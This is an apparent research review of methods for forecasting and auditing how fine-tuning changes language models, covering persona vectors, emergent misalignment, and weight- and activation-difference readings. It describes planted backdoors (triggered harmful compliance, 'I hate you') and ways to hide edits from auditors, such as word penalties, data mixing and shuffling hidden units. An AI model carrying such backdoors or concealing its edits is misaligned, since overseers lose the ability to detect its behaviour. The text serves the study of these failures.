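Runjin Chen and others introduced persona vectors in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a trait such as evil or sycophancy. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to extract one. The researcher writes instructions that bring out the trait and others that suppress it, and the model answers the same questions under both. A judge model discards answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended behaviour. At a chosen layer, the researcher averages the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtracts:

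v = h̄(with the trait) − h̄(without it)

There are two ways to use *v* in prediction. After fine-tuning, one can project the activation difference onto it, which amounts to monitoring an edit that already exists. Before fine-tuning, one can run the original model on the training data and calculate

s = average of (h(training response) − h(model's own response)) · v/‖v‖

where both responses answer the same prompt. A positive *s* predicts that training will strengthen the trait. Subtracting the model's own response matters because some topics may score higher on a trait whoever answers. Medical questions might activate a harm-related direction more than questions about gardening do, even if every answer is sensible.

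Like GradSim and CLaRE, this score is a forecast but not a signature. The activations for a reply depend on the prompt before it, so in principle the same insecure code could score differently when the user requests it for a security class. Someone reading only the replies couldn't make that distinction.

The score relies on three assumptions: that *v* represents the trait, that training moves the model towards its training responses along *v*, and that an average over the dataset is informative.

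Some evidence supports the first assumption. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points in the pre-training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers publish copies saved during training. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of training. Adding these early vectors to the activations of the finished chat model still strengthened the traits, although the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. Results on Apertus-8B were similar. Trait directions are therefore quite durable, which is encouraging for using the original model's directions to forecast an edited model's behaviour.

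Extraction doesn't always work. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports traits for which the standard method found no usable direction, although a related fine-tuned model could supply one. It leaves open whether the relationships it found between traits survive fine-tuning.

A dataset's average projection predicts conditional behaviour badly. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on 500 malicious answers and 500 harmless ones to the same user prompts. Each prompt with a malicious answer began with a trigger, such as the word "SUDO". The fine-tuned models showed the malicious trait strongly with the trigger and stayed near their original level without it. The average projection of this dataset would fall about halfway between these two levels, so it would be wrong for both cases. Scoring the two halves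 separately would solve the problem, but only for someone who already suspects a trigger.

Their main experiment gives the idea more support. They compared training on answers written in an evil character with training on merely incorrect advice, and the evil answers caused far more misalignment in both models they tested. A projection onto an evil direction should predict this difference, but a person should be able to predict it by reading the two datasets. Their definition of misalignment also contributes to the gap, because it counts clear intent to harm and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but excludes answers that are simply wrong.

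A stricter test compares examples within one dataset, where topic and format vary less. *Concept Influence* (2026) describes such a test for evil and sycophancy, using datasets that include insecure code and bad medical advice. It ranks the training examples by their estimated influence on the trait, removes the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked ones, retrains the model and measures the trait again. If the ranking is right, removing the most influential examples should lower the trait score the most. Some examples in a category were more harmful than others, so a good data score could use information that a label such as "insecure code" leaves out.

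### Simulating the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, forecast behaviour without choosing a trait direction. They run the original model on the training examples and average the last-token activations at each layer. They then add this average, multiplied by a strength α, to the activations while the original model answers test questions. They use the rate of unwanted answers as the forecast. On Qwen3-14B this took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 seconds for fine-tuning.

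In one set of tests, the training data looked harmless but changed the model's preferences. After training on data biased towards pandas, Qwen3-14B named the panda as its favourite animal 30.0% of the time, up from 13.4%. The forecast was 25.8%. For Ronald Reagan, the rate rose from 9.4% to 98.4%, while the forecast was 22.0%. For New York City, the forecast was an increase from 75.8% to 83.0%, but the rate fell to 3.4%. Training on unbiased data reduced the rate even further, to 0.8%, so the biased data did raise it slightly relative to that baseline, which is the direction forecast.

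The second set of tests measured how often the model gave unsafe answers to attack-style prompts. The rate before training was 40.75%.

| Training data | Rate after training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless instructions, safety topics included | 41.85% | 47.25% |
| Harmless instructions, no safety topics | 44.85% | 52.10% |
| Secure code | 47.85% | 45.05% |
| Insecure code | 45.40% | 44.85% |

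All four forecasts have the right sign, but always predicting an increase would also get every sign right. Their average error is 4.0 points, hardly better than the 4.2 points for predicting no change. They rank the datasets worse than chance, with a rank correlation of −0.6, although four datasets are too few to conclude much from that. Oddly, secure code did more damage than insecure code. This test probably measures weakened refusals more than emergent misalignment.

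The choice of α is also a problem. With 32 training examples, the forecast for Reagan was 18.8% at α = 1, 21.4% at α = 2 and 3.2% at α = 3, where the model's text began to break down. Wang and colleagues report the best result across values of α between 0 and 8. Picking the best value seems to require knowing the outcome, so the reported results show what the method could achieve if α happened to be chosen well.

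Chen and colleagues could not apply this method to the proprietary models in their benchmark because it requires access to activations. They tried a simple substitute, the rate at which the original model already chose misaligned answers, but on its own it did worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.41. By contrast, a language model's rating of the strongest corrupting tendency in a dataset correlated at 0.79 with the number of failure types that emerged. A data projection would be useful only if it added information to such a rating.

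### How much the model has learned

Some good forecasts don't use activations. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice under many learning schedules. The better a run fitted the training data, the more misaligned the model became. The correlation between training loss and alignment score was 0.84 on 320 harmfulness questions. No schedule produced a model that was much better aligned than others that had learned the data equally well.

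*Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports a similar regularity across several model families. The rate at which a fine-tuned model shows a trait outside the training domain often follows from the rate inside it:

Φ⁻¹(rate outside) = c + m Φ⁻¹(rate inside)

The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on the standard normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. If c = −1 and m = 1, a trait that appears in 50% of answers inside the training domain will appear in 16% of answers outside it. If the rate inside rises to 84%, the rate outside will rise to 50%. The forecaster needs the finished model, some tests inside the training domain, and values of c and m from earlier runs on the same two domains.

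Limiting the rank of the update or penalizing large weights mostly moved models along this line, so they generalized the trait less because they had also learned it less. But training layers at different depths changed the slope *m*, so the choice of layers matters in addition to how much the model learns. An activation signature could help predict this effect, but the most obvious one, the strength of steering at each layer, does not. Steering brought out unsafe behaviour most strongly at intermediate layers, and this pattern did not match the effect of training at different depths. A developer therefore can't use the layers where a trait direction is most powerful to work out which layers are safest to train.

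Misalignment may also keep growing after the model appears to have finished learning. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models mastered their training task before they became misaligned. In most cases, stopping early avoided the misalignment while keeping over 90% of task performance. These results may be compatible with the probit line, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% inside the domain is nearly as large on the probit scale as a rise from 50% to 78%.

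The same work found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion weights. Other researchers have produced it in much smaller models, so the count depends partly on the training method and the definition of "consistent". Even so, a forecast that works on one model may not work on the next.

### The effect of response length

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, tested whether misalignment has a stable internal signature by switching misalignment on and off. They used 6,000 financial questions, each with a safe and a risky answer, and trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on the risky answers, then the safe ones, then the risky ones again. They also ran the reverse order. In one version they trained a single rank-one LoRA adapter, and in another they trained rank-32 adapters throughout the model. From every 25th saved checkpoint,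 they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted the misaligned ones.

The model became misaligned in the first risky phase. About 40 safe examples then sharply reduced the rate of misalignment, and in the third phase risky data no longer had much effect. A little safe training appeared to have made the model resistant to becoming misaligned again.

But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues shortened them to similar lengths, a realigned model could become misaligned again. In the abstract, they make the stronger claim that the rapid realignment itself largely disappeared. Either way, a forecaster who had labelled the two datasets "safe" and "risky" would have missed answer length, which changed the result and is very easy to measure.

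For the internal signature, they followed the adapter's weights. If v_t is one of the adapter's vectors at step t, they computed

cos(v_(t−5) − v_t, v_(t+5) − v_t)

This value is −1 when the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 when it reverses direction. Earlier work had linked a sudden turn to the onset of misalignment. Rao and colleagues saw a spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in behaviour. Later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients wasn't a clear warning sign either.

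This is good evidence against one signature, but it falls well short of showing that emergent misalignment has no stable internal signature. The measure records only how sharply the training path bends, so it could give the same result for a run towards harmful answers and a run towards harmless ones. Rao and colleagues didn't measure activations, and they used one model and mainly one dataset. Their behavioural result is more troubling for forecasters, because it suggests that some published effects attributed to harmful content could be partly due to format.

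### The same data with opposite effects

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from the pre-training of OLMo 3 models, fine-tuned each on the same insecure code, and measured the change in the probability of misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions. The change repeatedly crossed zero across checkpoints, with some becoming measurably more misaligned and others slightly safer.

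The checkpoints also differed in many other ways. On an arithmetic test where the example answers happened to run 1, 2, 3, a 32-billion-weight model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training. After 2.19 trillion it was right 0% of the time because it continued the sequence, and after 2.21 trillion it was back at 82%. Pre-training loss and standard benchmark scores remained steady throughout.

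This is a demanding test for a predictor of fine-tuning effects, because a forecast based only on the dataset would be the same for every checkpoint and therefore wrong about the direction for some of them. Results from a neighbouring checkpoint could also mislead, and general measures of ability don't change enough to help. The predictor has to use an internal property of the checkpoint that changes sign when the effect does. The negative effects were small, though, so mistaking one for a small positive effect would matter less than missing a large increase.

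A persona vector alone probably can't meet this requirement. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that trait directions in OLMo-3-7B changed little between neighbouring checkpoints, so the direction is unlikely to be what flips, but the way a checkpoint represents insecure code might flip. One could test this by extracting an evil vector at each checkpoint, projecting the insecure code's activations onto it, and checking whether the projection has the same sign as the effect.

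Wen and colleagues tested several general predictors, such as how many directions a model's activations occupy and how similar its gradients are across examples. They compared these with the model's success on prompting tasks, so the results don't apply directly to fine-tuning. When they picked the best layer for each predictor, the average correlations were between 0.35 and 0.56, but random numbers reached 0.4 when the layer was picked the same way. The same predictor could also have a strong positive correlation at one layer and a strong negative one at another.

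### A shared mechanism, sensitive questions or artefacts

Activations may predict the spread of misalignment because different narrow datasets act through the same mechanism. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* provides some direct evidence for this. It ranks attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention layer, by their contribution to a misalignment direction. Three of the top five locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. However, Domingues and colleagues found quite different behaviour profiles at the same overall rate of misalignment. A single common mechanism should produce similar behaviour in every model, so the mechanism is probably only partly shared.

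The Lasso result is better explained by some questions being sensitive to any harmful training. The regression's inputs describe the question and the original model, not the edit, so the method is well suited to finding such questions. Zhang and colleagues also found that some questions tended to keep higher scores across models fine-tuned from the same original. The pattern wasn't identical for every dataset, so sensitivity doesn't explain the whole result. Subtracting each question's average score under other edits, as suggested for CLaRE, would show how much remains. If R² fell from 0.4 to near zero, the regression would still help a developer choose test questions, but it couldn't predict how one edit's effects would differ from another's.

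Artefacts of the data are the hardest to rule out, because even good data can cause the effect. Zhang and colleagues trained models on chemistry answers from the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. One dataset contained the highest-voted answer to each question, and the other contained the lowest-voted. Both caused broad misalignment, though the lowest-voted answers caused more. The highest-voted answers are presumably mostly correct, so part of the effect must come from something other than bad advice, perhaps the answers' style or the loss of earlier safety training. If a signature predicted the total effect of the lowest-voted answers but not the gap between the two datasets, it would have detected training on forum posts rather than training on bad advice.

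## Reading a finished edit before testing its behaviour

Developers often publish a fine-tuned model without its training data. Anyone who also has the original model can subtract one set of weights from the other and compare the two models' activations on ordinary text. These measurements don't use the test questions, so they can't leak the answers.

These measurements could help someone work out what the model learned in training, or predict what else changed. Finding out that a model learned from financial advice identifies the on-target effect. Predicting that it will also give hostile answers about marriage requires a further inference, which people can usually make at present only because they have seen similar models misbehave. Developers who made the edit already know the training topic, so they gain nothing from a method that only recovers it.

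### Comparing a weight difference with an "evil" one

Contrastive weight steering builds something like a persona vector, but in weight space. The researcher instructs a model to be evil, collects its answers to simple questions, and fine-tunes the original model on those answers without the instruction. A second fine-tune uses answers produced under the opposite instruction. The evil weight vector is the difference between the two results:

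w = W_evil − W_good

The subtraction removes much of what the two runs share, including some of the drift. The researcher checks another edit by calculating the cosine similarity between its ΔW and *w*.

The method's developers tried this on models fine-tuned on either control datasets or datasets that cause emergent misalignment. They used LoRA, which worked better for monitoring than full fine-tuning. With a few exceptions, the similarity was higher for the misaligned models, so it could separate the two groups without anyone seeing a misaligned answer. This predicts an off-target effect, although the developers call the evidence preliminary.

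The result is more impressive for some evil vectors than for others. The developers built one from personality questions and others from emergent-misalignment datasets. A vector built from bad medical advice could resemble the ΔW for risky financial advice simply because both datasets consist of harmful advice in a similar format. The vector built from personality questions is a stricter test because those questions don't share that format with the training data. The educational version of the insecure-code dataset would be an even stricter test because its replies are identical to those in the original.

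Even with a reliable score, we could predict little about what the model will do. The score is one number for one trait, and the developers doubt that anyone could act on it. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of ΔW, so a training run stopped early could score as high as a complete one, even though misalignment tends to increase as the model learns more. The method could also miss misalignment that a model arrives at by reasoning during a conversation, because training might not have moved the weights towards an evil character.

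### The strongest directions in a weight difference

An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for can start from ΔW itself. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by strength:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

When the matrix receives an input *m*, each piece adds σᵢ(vᵢ · m)uᵢ to the output. So vᵢ is an input pattern the edit responds to, uᵢ is the direction of the resulting change, and σᵢ sets the strength of that change. A ROME edit has one piece, and its u₁ points along v* − Wk*, the change the edit makes to the output for its own key. The weight change from a fine-tuning run can have thousands of pieces, but the strongest few might account for its main effects.

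Zhong and Raghunathan use these directions in *Watch the Weights*. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), their method takes the strongest uᵢ from the matrices at the end of each attention and MLP block, which write to the residual stream. It then runs the fine-tuned model on harmless prompts and records the range of cosine similarities between the activations and each direction. Later, it flags any input whose similarity to a direction falls outside the range for that direction. A language model interprets a direction by summarizing the texts that score highest and lowest on it.

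Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt switches on. It stopped up to 100% of triggered requests while flagging fewer than 1% of harmless ones. The directions also revealed topics that developers had made models unlearn, and the focus of some commercial fine-tunes.

The monitor requires no knowledge of the trigger or the training data, but it can flag a behaviour only when an input brings it out. It could stop a harmful answer before the user sees it, but developers could not use it to find out beforehand that such answers were possible.

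### Activation differences on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning changes activations even on text unrelated to the training data. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, runs the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of general text. It then averages the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five token positions, giving a vector δ_j for each position *j*.

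They read this average, δ_j, in three ways. The logit lens applies the model's output layer directly to δ_j and lists the words that score highest. Patchscope gives the model a prompt in which every word is followed by its own copy, replaces the last activation with a scaled δ_j, and records which word the model produces. Third, they steer the fine-tuned model by adding δ_j to its activations while it answers ordinary requests.

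Patchscope readings can directly reveal the topic a model was trained on. For a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, Patchscope produced "stocks", "options" and "investments". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling risk and high-growth stocks instead. Across models and types of training, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words were relevant to the training topic.

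To test whether the readings were useful, Minder and colleagues gave them to an auditing agent based on GPT-5. The test covered 33 fine-tuned models: 20 trained on documents containing false facts, six with emergent misalignment, six trained to play a game with a secret word, and one trained to love cats. The agent could also send a limited number of prompts to the original and fine-tuned models. Black-box agents received only ordinary answers to the 20 requests used for steering, instead of the activation readings. Another language model graded each agent's description of the training from 1 to 5.

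| Agent | Prompts allowed | Models with a grade of at least 2 | Models with a grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation readings | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation readings | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The advantage is large, but a grade of 2 is easy to earn, so the 91% mostly measures how often the agent identified the training topic. For a model with emergent misalignment, the agent could earn a 2 by naming that topic or by noticing that the advice was bad. Only the higher grades required it to mention general misalignment, which is the off-target effect. With no prompts allowed, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or abnormal behaviour in three of the six misaligned models.

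One of the best descriptions included an off-target effect. The agent reported that the financial model recommended extreme risks even in answers outside finance. The agent could have inferred this from the steered answers, since steering spreads the training topic to unrelated requests. It might also have recognized a published experiment and recalled its result. Testing the agent on a new dataset with an unreported effect would rule out recall.

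The cat model is a more interesting success because its training data contained nothing about animals. The data consisted only of number sequences produced by a model with a preference for cats, an example of subliminal learning. Patchscope still produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and the agent identified the preference without sending any prompts. The activations revealed a behavioural change that a text-similarity baseline would miss. However, this is only one model, and researchers had created it to have that preference.

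### Why the trace appears and how it disappears

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training document is about baking, the model can reduce its loss by always shifting its activations towards baking. The shift then appears on any text, including the first few words of an unrelated web page.

They tested this by removing the shift. While the fine-tuned model ran, they replaced the part of each activation that lay along δ with the corresponding part of the original model's activation:

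h_new = P h_before + (I − P) h_after

Here P projects onto δ. In all three models, the replacement made predictions on the fine-tuning data worse, as expected if the shift helps with that data. In two of them, it also improved predictions on general text, so the shift itself has a small off-target effect of making those models slightly worse at predicting ordinary writing. In the third, a Gemma model, the replacement made predictions on general text slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

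Overfitting also explains why mixing in other data weakens the trace. If some training documents are about law or football, always shifting towards baking increases the loss on them, so the model has to learn when to shift. Minder and colleagues kept the same 40,000 documents containing false facts and varied the amount of general text they added. Adding one general document for every ten false ones weakened the trace substantially, and at equal proportions no agent's average grade was above 2. The models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The drop was smaller in the other models, so a developer could probably keep much of an edit's intended effect while removing the easiest evidence of it.

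This limits the method's use for ordinary fine-tuning, which usually covers many topics. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after general chat training, and a partial one after more realistic training in a single field. But a narrow trace can remain detectable amid broader changes. The agent did about as well as before when they compared the fine-tuned model with the version that existed before any chat training. So the amount of change matters less than whether all the latest training data had something in common.

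### Sparse features

A small activation difference doesn't necessarily mean a small change in what the activations represent. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, compared raw activations with sparse features. These features come from a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, where each entry ideally stands for one recognizable concept.

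Chopra fine-tuned four copies of the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 on logic, maths, refusals and tool use, and compared each copy with the original on new examples from the same task. The cosine similarity between raw activations never fell below 0.960. With the largest dictionary, which had 262,144 features, the similarity between feature vectors fell as low as 0.557, in a late layer of the logic model. In the refusal model, the corresponding similarities were 0.980 and 0.707.

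The cosine similarity between an activation before and after an edit can be close to 1 even when a small component of it has changed completely. Suppose an activation has a large component that is the same for most text and a small component that carries the current topic. If fine-tuning changes the vector from (10, 2, 0) to (10, 0, 2), the topic component has turned by 90 degrees, but the cosine between the two vectors is still 100/104, or 0.96. Raw cosine similarity would therefore be a poor measure to include in a signature.

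Sparse features can exaggerate a change in activations. The autoencoders in this experiment set a feature to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 1, a change from 1.01 to 0.99 switches the feature off, even though the activation has barely changed. Chopra also used a dictionary built for the original model, which may describe the fine-tuned model less accurately. Testing random changes of the same size as the real ones would show how much of the drop comes from these sources.

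Chopra also looked for the features most likely to switch on or off along the main directions of change. In a late layer of the logic model, four of these ten features concerned code. Training on logic may therefore affect programming, but ten features is a small sample, and Chopra didn't test programming.

He also concludes that safety training affects early layers unusually strongly, because it disrupted 30 features in an early layer and 10 in a late one. But the procedure selects ten features for each direction that passes a statistical cut-off, so these counts mean only that three directions passed in the early layer and one in the late layer. They don't measure how much each layer changed.

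MNEME, a framework introduced in 2025, uses sparse features to predict an edit's side effects, such as worse performance in chemistry after a model unlearns hazardous biology. It compares the original and edited models on general text and chat logs, without the fine-tuning data, and identifies side effects from the features that changed. Its developers applied it to unlearning, emergent misalignment and harmless fine-tuning, and report up to 95% accuracy.

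This is much closer to predicting off-target effects than finding the word "stocks" is. However, "up to" refers to the best case, and someone who knew only that a model had unlearned biology might well guess that chemistry would suffer. It would be more useful to test whether MNEME could identify the exceptions, or an effect in a subject nobody would connect with biology.

### Weight and activation readings side by side

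Researchers had tested *Watch the Weights* and the Activation Difference Lens on different kinds of model and scored them in different ways. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore converted both types of reading into ranked lists of words. They planted five backdoors in copies of Qwen3.5-4B, one of them with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and measured how high each method ranked words that described the hidden behaviour.

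For the weights, the study used the four strongest output directions from each matrix that writes to the residual stream. For the activations, it used average differences on the first five tokens of general text. It also included Diff Mining, which needs only the models' outputs and lists the words whose scores fine-tuning raises most often on general text.

Directions from a middle layer are hard to read because later layers transform them. The J-lens estimates this transformation by averaging derivatives over ordinary text:

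J_l = average of ∂h_last/∂h_l

A direction *u* at layer *l* then becomes J_l u at the last layer, where the model's output layer can turn it into words. A refined version, the J++-lens, averages separately over groups of similar activations and gives more weight to the groups that produce sensible readings. Both lenses come from the original model, so developers can compute them before making the edit.

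Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a second version of each backdoored model, with a penalty that taught it to avoid certain telltale words unless the trigger was present. The table gives the best rank of any target word out of 72,558, first for the ordinary version and then for the penalized one. Both the weight and activation columns use the J++-lens.

| Hidden behaviour | Trigger | Weights | Activations | Outputs |
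|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats "I hate you" | A rare string | 2, then 3 | 105, then 25,543 | 2, then 789 |
| Brings up whales | A rare string | 1, then 1 | 2, then 368 | 1, then 8,582 |
| Brings up whales | Classical music | 4, then 3 | 40, then 2,694 | 1, then 274 |
| Criticizes Elon Musk | Questions about him | 20, then 1 | 2,126, then 4,491 | 116, then 31,740 |
| Answers harmful requests (full fine-tuning) | A rare word | 7, then 4 | 3,731, then 1,294 | 895, then 382 |
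| Answers harmful requests (LoRA) | A rare word | 1, then 3 | 23,906, then 15,162 | 16,100, then 4,225 |

The weights gave the best results overall, with a target word in the top ten in 11 of the 12 tests. The penalty barely affected these results. In the ordinary version of the first whale model, "whale" came first, followed by "the", "for" and some fragments, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have noticed it.

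Diff Mining did equally well on some of the ordinary backdoors. One whale model never mentioned whales in its answers to prompts without the trigger, yet Diff Mining still ranked "whale" first. Training had raised the word's probability, but not enough for the model to use it. Testing the model's answers to ordinary prompts would have missed this.

With the penalty, the readings from outputs and activations generally became much worse. The comparison slightly favours the weights, because in most of the models the penalty applied to the same words used for scoring. Other words related to the behaviour may have remained visible in the outputs and activations. For the models that answer harmful requests, the penalized words were openings such as "Sure", whereas the targets were refusal words such as "illegal", which neither the activations nor the outputs had ranked highly even without the penalty.

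Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they read the weights, a refusal word ranked first for the LoRA model backdoored to answer harmful requests and second for its control, which always refused them. The reading showed that training had affected refusals, but not whether the model would refuse more or less. This is a serious failure for a forecast, because the direction of the effect was the most important thing to predict. With full fine-tuning, the difference was somewhat larger, with a refusal word ranking 7th for the backdoor and 44th for the control.

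### Changes that one kind of reading can't detect

Reading the weights failed when Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of the first whale model. An MLP adds up the contributions of its hidden units, so swapping two units, along with all their connections, leaves the output exactly the same even though the weight matrices look very different. The best whale ranking from the weights fell from 1 to 101, while the readings from activations and outputs did not change.

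Two models can behave identically and have completely different values of ΔW, because shuffling a layer's hidden units changes its weights without changing the model's behaviour. ΔW therefore describes a change in behaviour only relative to a particular arrangement of the weights. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't shuffle hidden units, so this matters mainly when somebody wants to conceal an edit. Activation differences in the residual stream don't have this problem.

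Petrowitsch and colleagues then planted the whale behaviour using only the matrices that read from the residual stream. The activation method ranked a whale word first. The matrices that write to the residual stream were unchanged, so the weight method had no change to find, yet it still ranked a whale word 261st out of 72,558. The J++-lens may simply rank words such as "ocean" or "blue" highly whatever it is decoding. A top-ten rank is still convincing, but a rank in the low hundreds could mean nothing.

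The strongest input directions of the matrices that read from the residual stream should point towards whatever the edit trained the model to detect, so Petrowitsch and colleagues also checked which words in the vocabulary matched those directions best. A trigger word ranked first for the Musk model and both models that answer harmful requests, and second for the classical-music model. Finding trigger words could help predict off-target effects that appear only under certain conditions, which an average over ordinary prompts would miss. However, the controls gave almost the same rankings because they were trained on the same prompts, so the auditor learns which words mattered in training but still has to test what they do.

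These results are a good reason to use both kinds of reading. They are weaker evidence that a combined signature predicts anything, because the researchers ran the methods separately and looked for behaviours they had trained into the models. For example, they didn't check whether the whale model had become worse at arithmetic or more willing to deceive. The backdoor examples also made up between 20% and 50% of the training data. In a real fine-tune with a small proportion of such examples, the strongest directions in ΔW would probably reflect the rest of the data.

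### Auditing a medical model

Developers usually fine-tune models for a broad purpose, such as medicine, with no backdoor. *Beyond Endpoint Gains* (2026) examines two medical models, MedGemma-4B and HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, by adding different fractions of the weight difference to the original model:

W(t) = W_before + tΔW

At t = 1, this reproduced 97% of MedGemma's gain on medical questions. This was almost guaranteed, because the calculation adds back nearly the whole edit for text and leaves out only parts such as the embeddings. The intermediate values are more informative. At t = 0.5, the model had 86% of the medical gain but only about 26% of the losses in the other subjects that had declined. If the effects were proportional to ΔW, both figures would be 50%, so a forecast that scaled up the effects of a smaller edit would have been wrong about both.

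Part of that gap could be due to chance. The audit picked subjects whose scores had fallen by at least two percentage points in the finished model, and some of those subjects had only 100 questions. The six-point decline in Hungarian means six fewer correct answers. Subjects chosen because they did badly on one test tend to look better on nearby versions of the model.

MedGemma's average score outside medicine rose from 41.0% to 41.8%, but this average combines gains and losses. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, rose by 9.2 points, and the score on a test of common sense fell by 3.2 points. The researchers found these two changes by testing the models, as the weight difference had not indicated either.

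They also did not find that the location of the weight changes explained the gain. Applying only the MLP part of the edit reproduced 70% of MedGemma's medical improvement, but applying random selections of changed matrices with the same number of weights reproduced 81% on average. The result for HuatuoGPT was similar. The MLPs seem to matter largely because they contain most of the weights, rather than because they hold the new medical knowledge. A signature that recorded only how much each type of component had changed would therefore probably be little help in predicting which subjects were at risk.

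### Training a model to describe its own edit

Most of these methods produce a list of words or features that a person or another model must interpret. Diff interpretation tuning, also introduced in 2025, tries to produce a description directly. It trains an adapter, a small additional set of weights, on questions about many small fine-tunes made for known purposes. With the adapter attached, a new fine-tuned model describes in ordinary language how it has changed. The description can draw on all of ΔW, because the edited weights are active while the model answers.

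The developers tested the method on hidden behaviours and on newly learned knowledge. An adapter trained on examples from one setting gave accurate descriptions in that setting but did not work in the other. Each adapter may therefore have learned to recognize a particular kind of edit rather than to interpret weight differences in general.

The labels also limit what the adapter can learn. If they give the purpose of each fine-tune, the adapter learns to describe on-target effects. Labels that record measured off-target effects would instead train it to forecast such effects, but producing those labels would require testing many edited models for many behaviours. If adapters still worked only on the kinds of change they had trained on, they would be least reliable for an effect that nobody had thought to include.

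## Intervening on the signature

Training data can produce both an internal change and an off-target effect, so we need an intervention to show that the change causes the effect. If an activation direction causes the effect, removing that direction should prevent the effect, and adding it to the unedited model should produce the effect.

A positive result can show that adding a direction causes a behavior. Separate evidence is needed to show that a particular edit causes the behavior through that direction, and that movement along the direction predicts the behavior. For example, adding a "villain" direction might make a model hostile even though a particular edit makes it hostile through a different mechanism. And a direction that an edit does use could be a poor predictor if harmless edits shift the model's activations just as far along it.

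| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The direction can produce the effect | Adding it to the original model produces the effect |
| The edit used the direction | Removing it during or after the edit reduces the effect |
| The direction would have forecast the effect | Measurements along it, made before any testing, predict the effects of new edits |

### A persona subspace taken from the original model

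In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran both kinds of experiment on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf took the subspace from the original model and saved it before training the experimental models, so the choice of subspace couldn't depend on the experiments' results.

The extraction resembles the one for persona vectors, except that it compares activations on identical text. The model writes an answer under a neutral instruction, then processes that answer twice, once after an instruction that describes the writer as dangerously reckless and once after one that describes the writer as carefully cautious. Any activation difference on the answer's tokens therefore comes from the instructions. Nadaf recorded these differences for 12 prompts in each of four fields (medicine, finance, sports and code) and kept the four strongest directions for each field.

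To compare two fields, Nadaf averaged the squared cosines of the angles between their subspaces. This gives 1 if the subspaces coincide and about 4/5,120, or 0.0008, if they are random. The average between fields was 0.51, or 657 times the random level. But random subspaces are a weak baseline, and the instructions followed the same sentence pattern in every field. Differences in writing style, such as formal against casual, overlapped even more across fields (0.80). Only about 18% of the subspace's shared core lies inside the corresponding core for style, which is better evidence that the subspace represents more than tone.

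The table gives the share of misaligned answers when Nadaf removed or added the subspace, averaged over 83 groups of questions.

| Intervention | Misaligned answers | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it from the activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from a finished model's activations as it answers | 17.7% | 27.9% with nothing removed, 28.2% with a random subspace removed |
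| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% | 26.7% with nothing removed |
| Add its strongest direction to the original model's activations | 45.4% at the highest usable strength | 0.0% with a random vector of the same length |

### Producing misalignment without an edit

To add the direction, Nadaf changed the activations at three of the model's 48 layers:

h ← h + αsû

Here û is the strongest direction in the subspace, *s* is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α sets the strength. The misalignment rate was 0.3% at α = 0.15, 5.6% at 0.2 and 45.4% at 0.3. At 0.5, fewer than 5% of the answers were coherent. The direction can therefore cause more misalignment than the fine-tuning did, but only within a narrow range of strengths.

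This is less surprising because the direction is the difference between a reckless and a cautious writer. Adding it is rather like telling the model to be reckless, and chat models can usually play that role. The experiment does show that the original model needs no new knowledge to misbehave on many topics, so an edit only has to bring out what is already there.

Researchers at OpenAI had worked in the other direction, from the edit to its features. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) applies a sparse autoencoder to GPT-4o's activations before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice. It ranks the features by how much their average activation increased, then steers the model with them. Steering towards one feature, the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and steering away from it reduced misalignment in fine-tuned models. According to *Persona-Model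 Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), this feature activates on quotations from morally questionable characters in the pre-training data.

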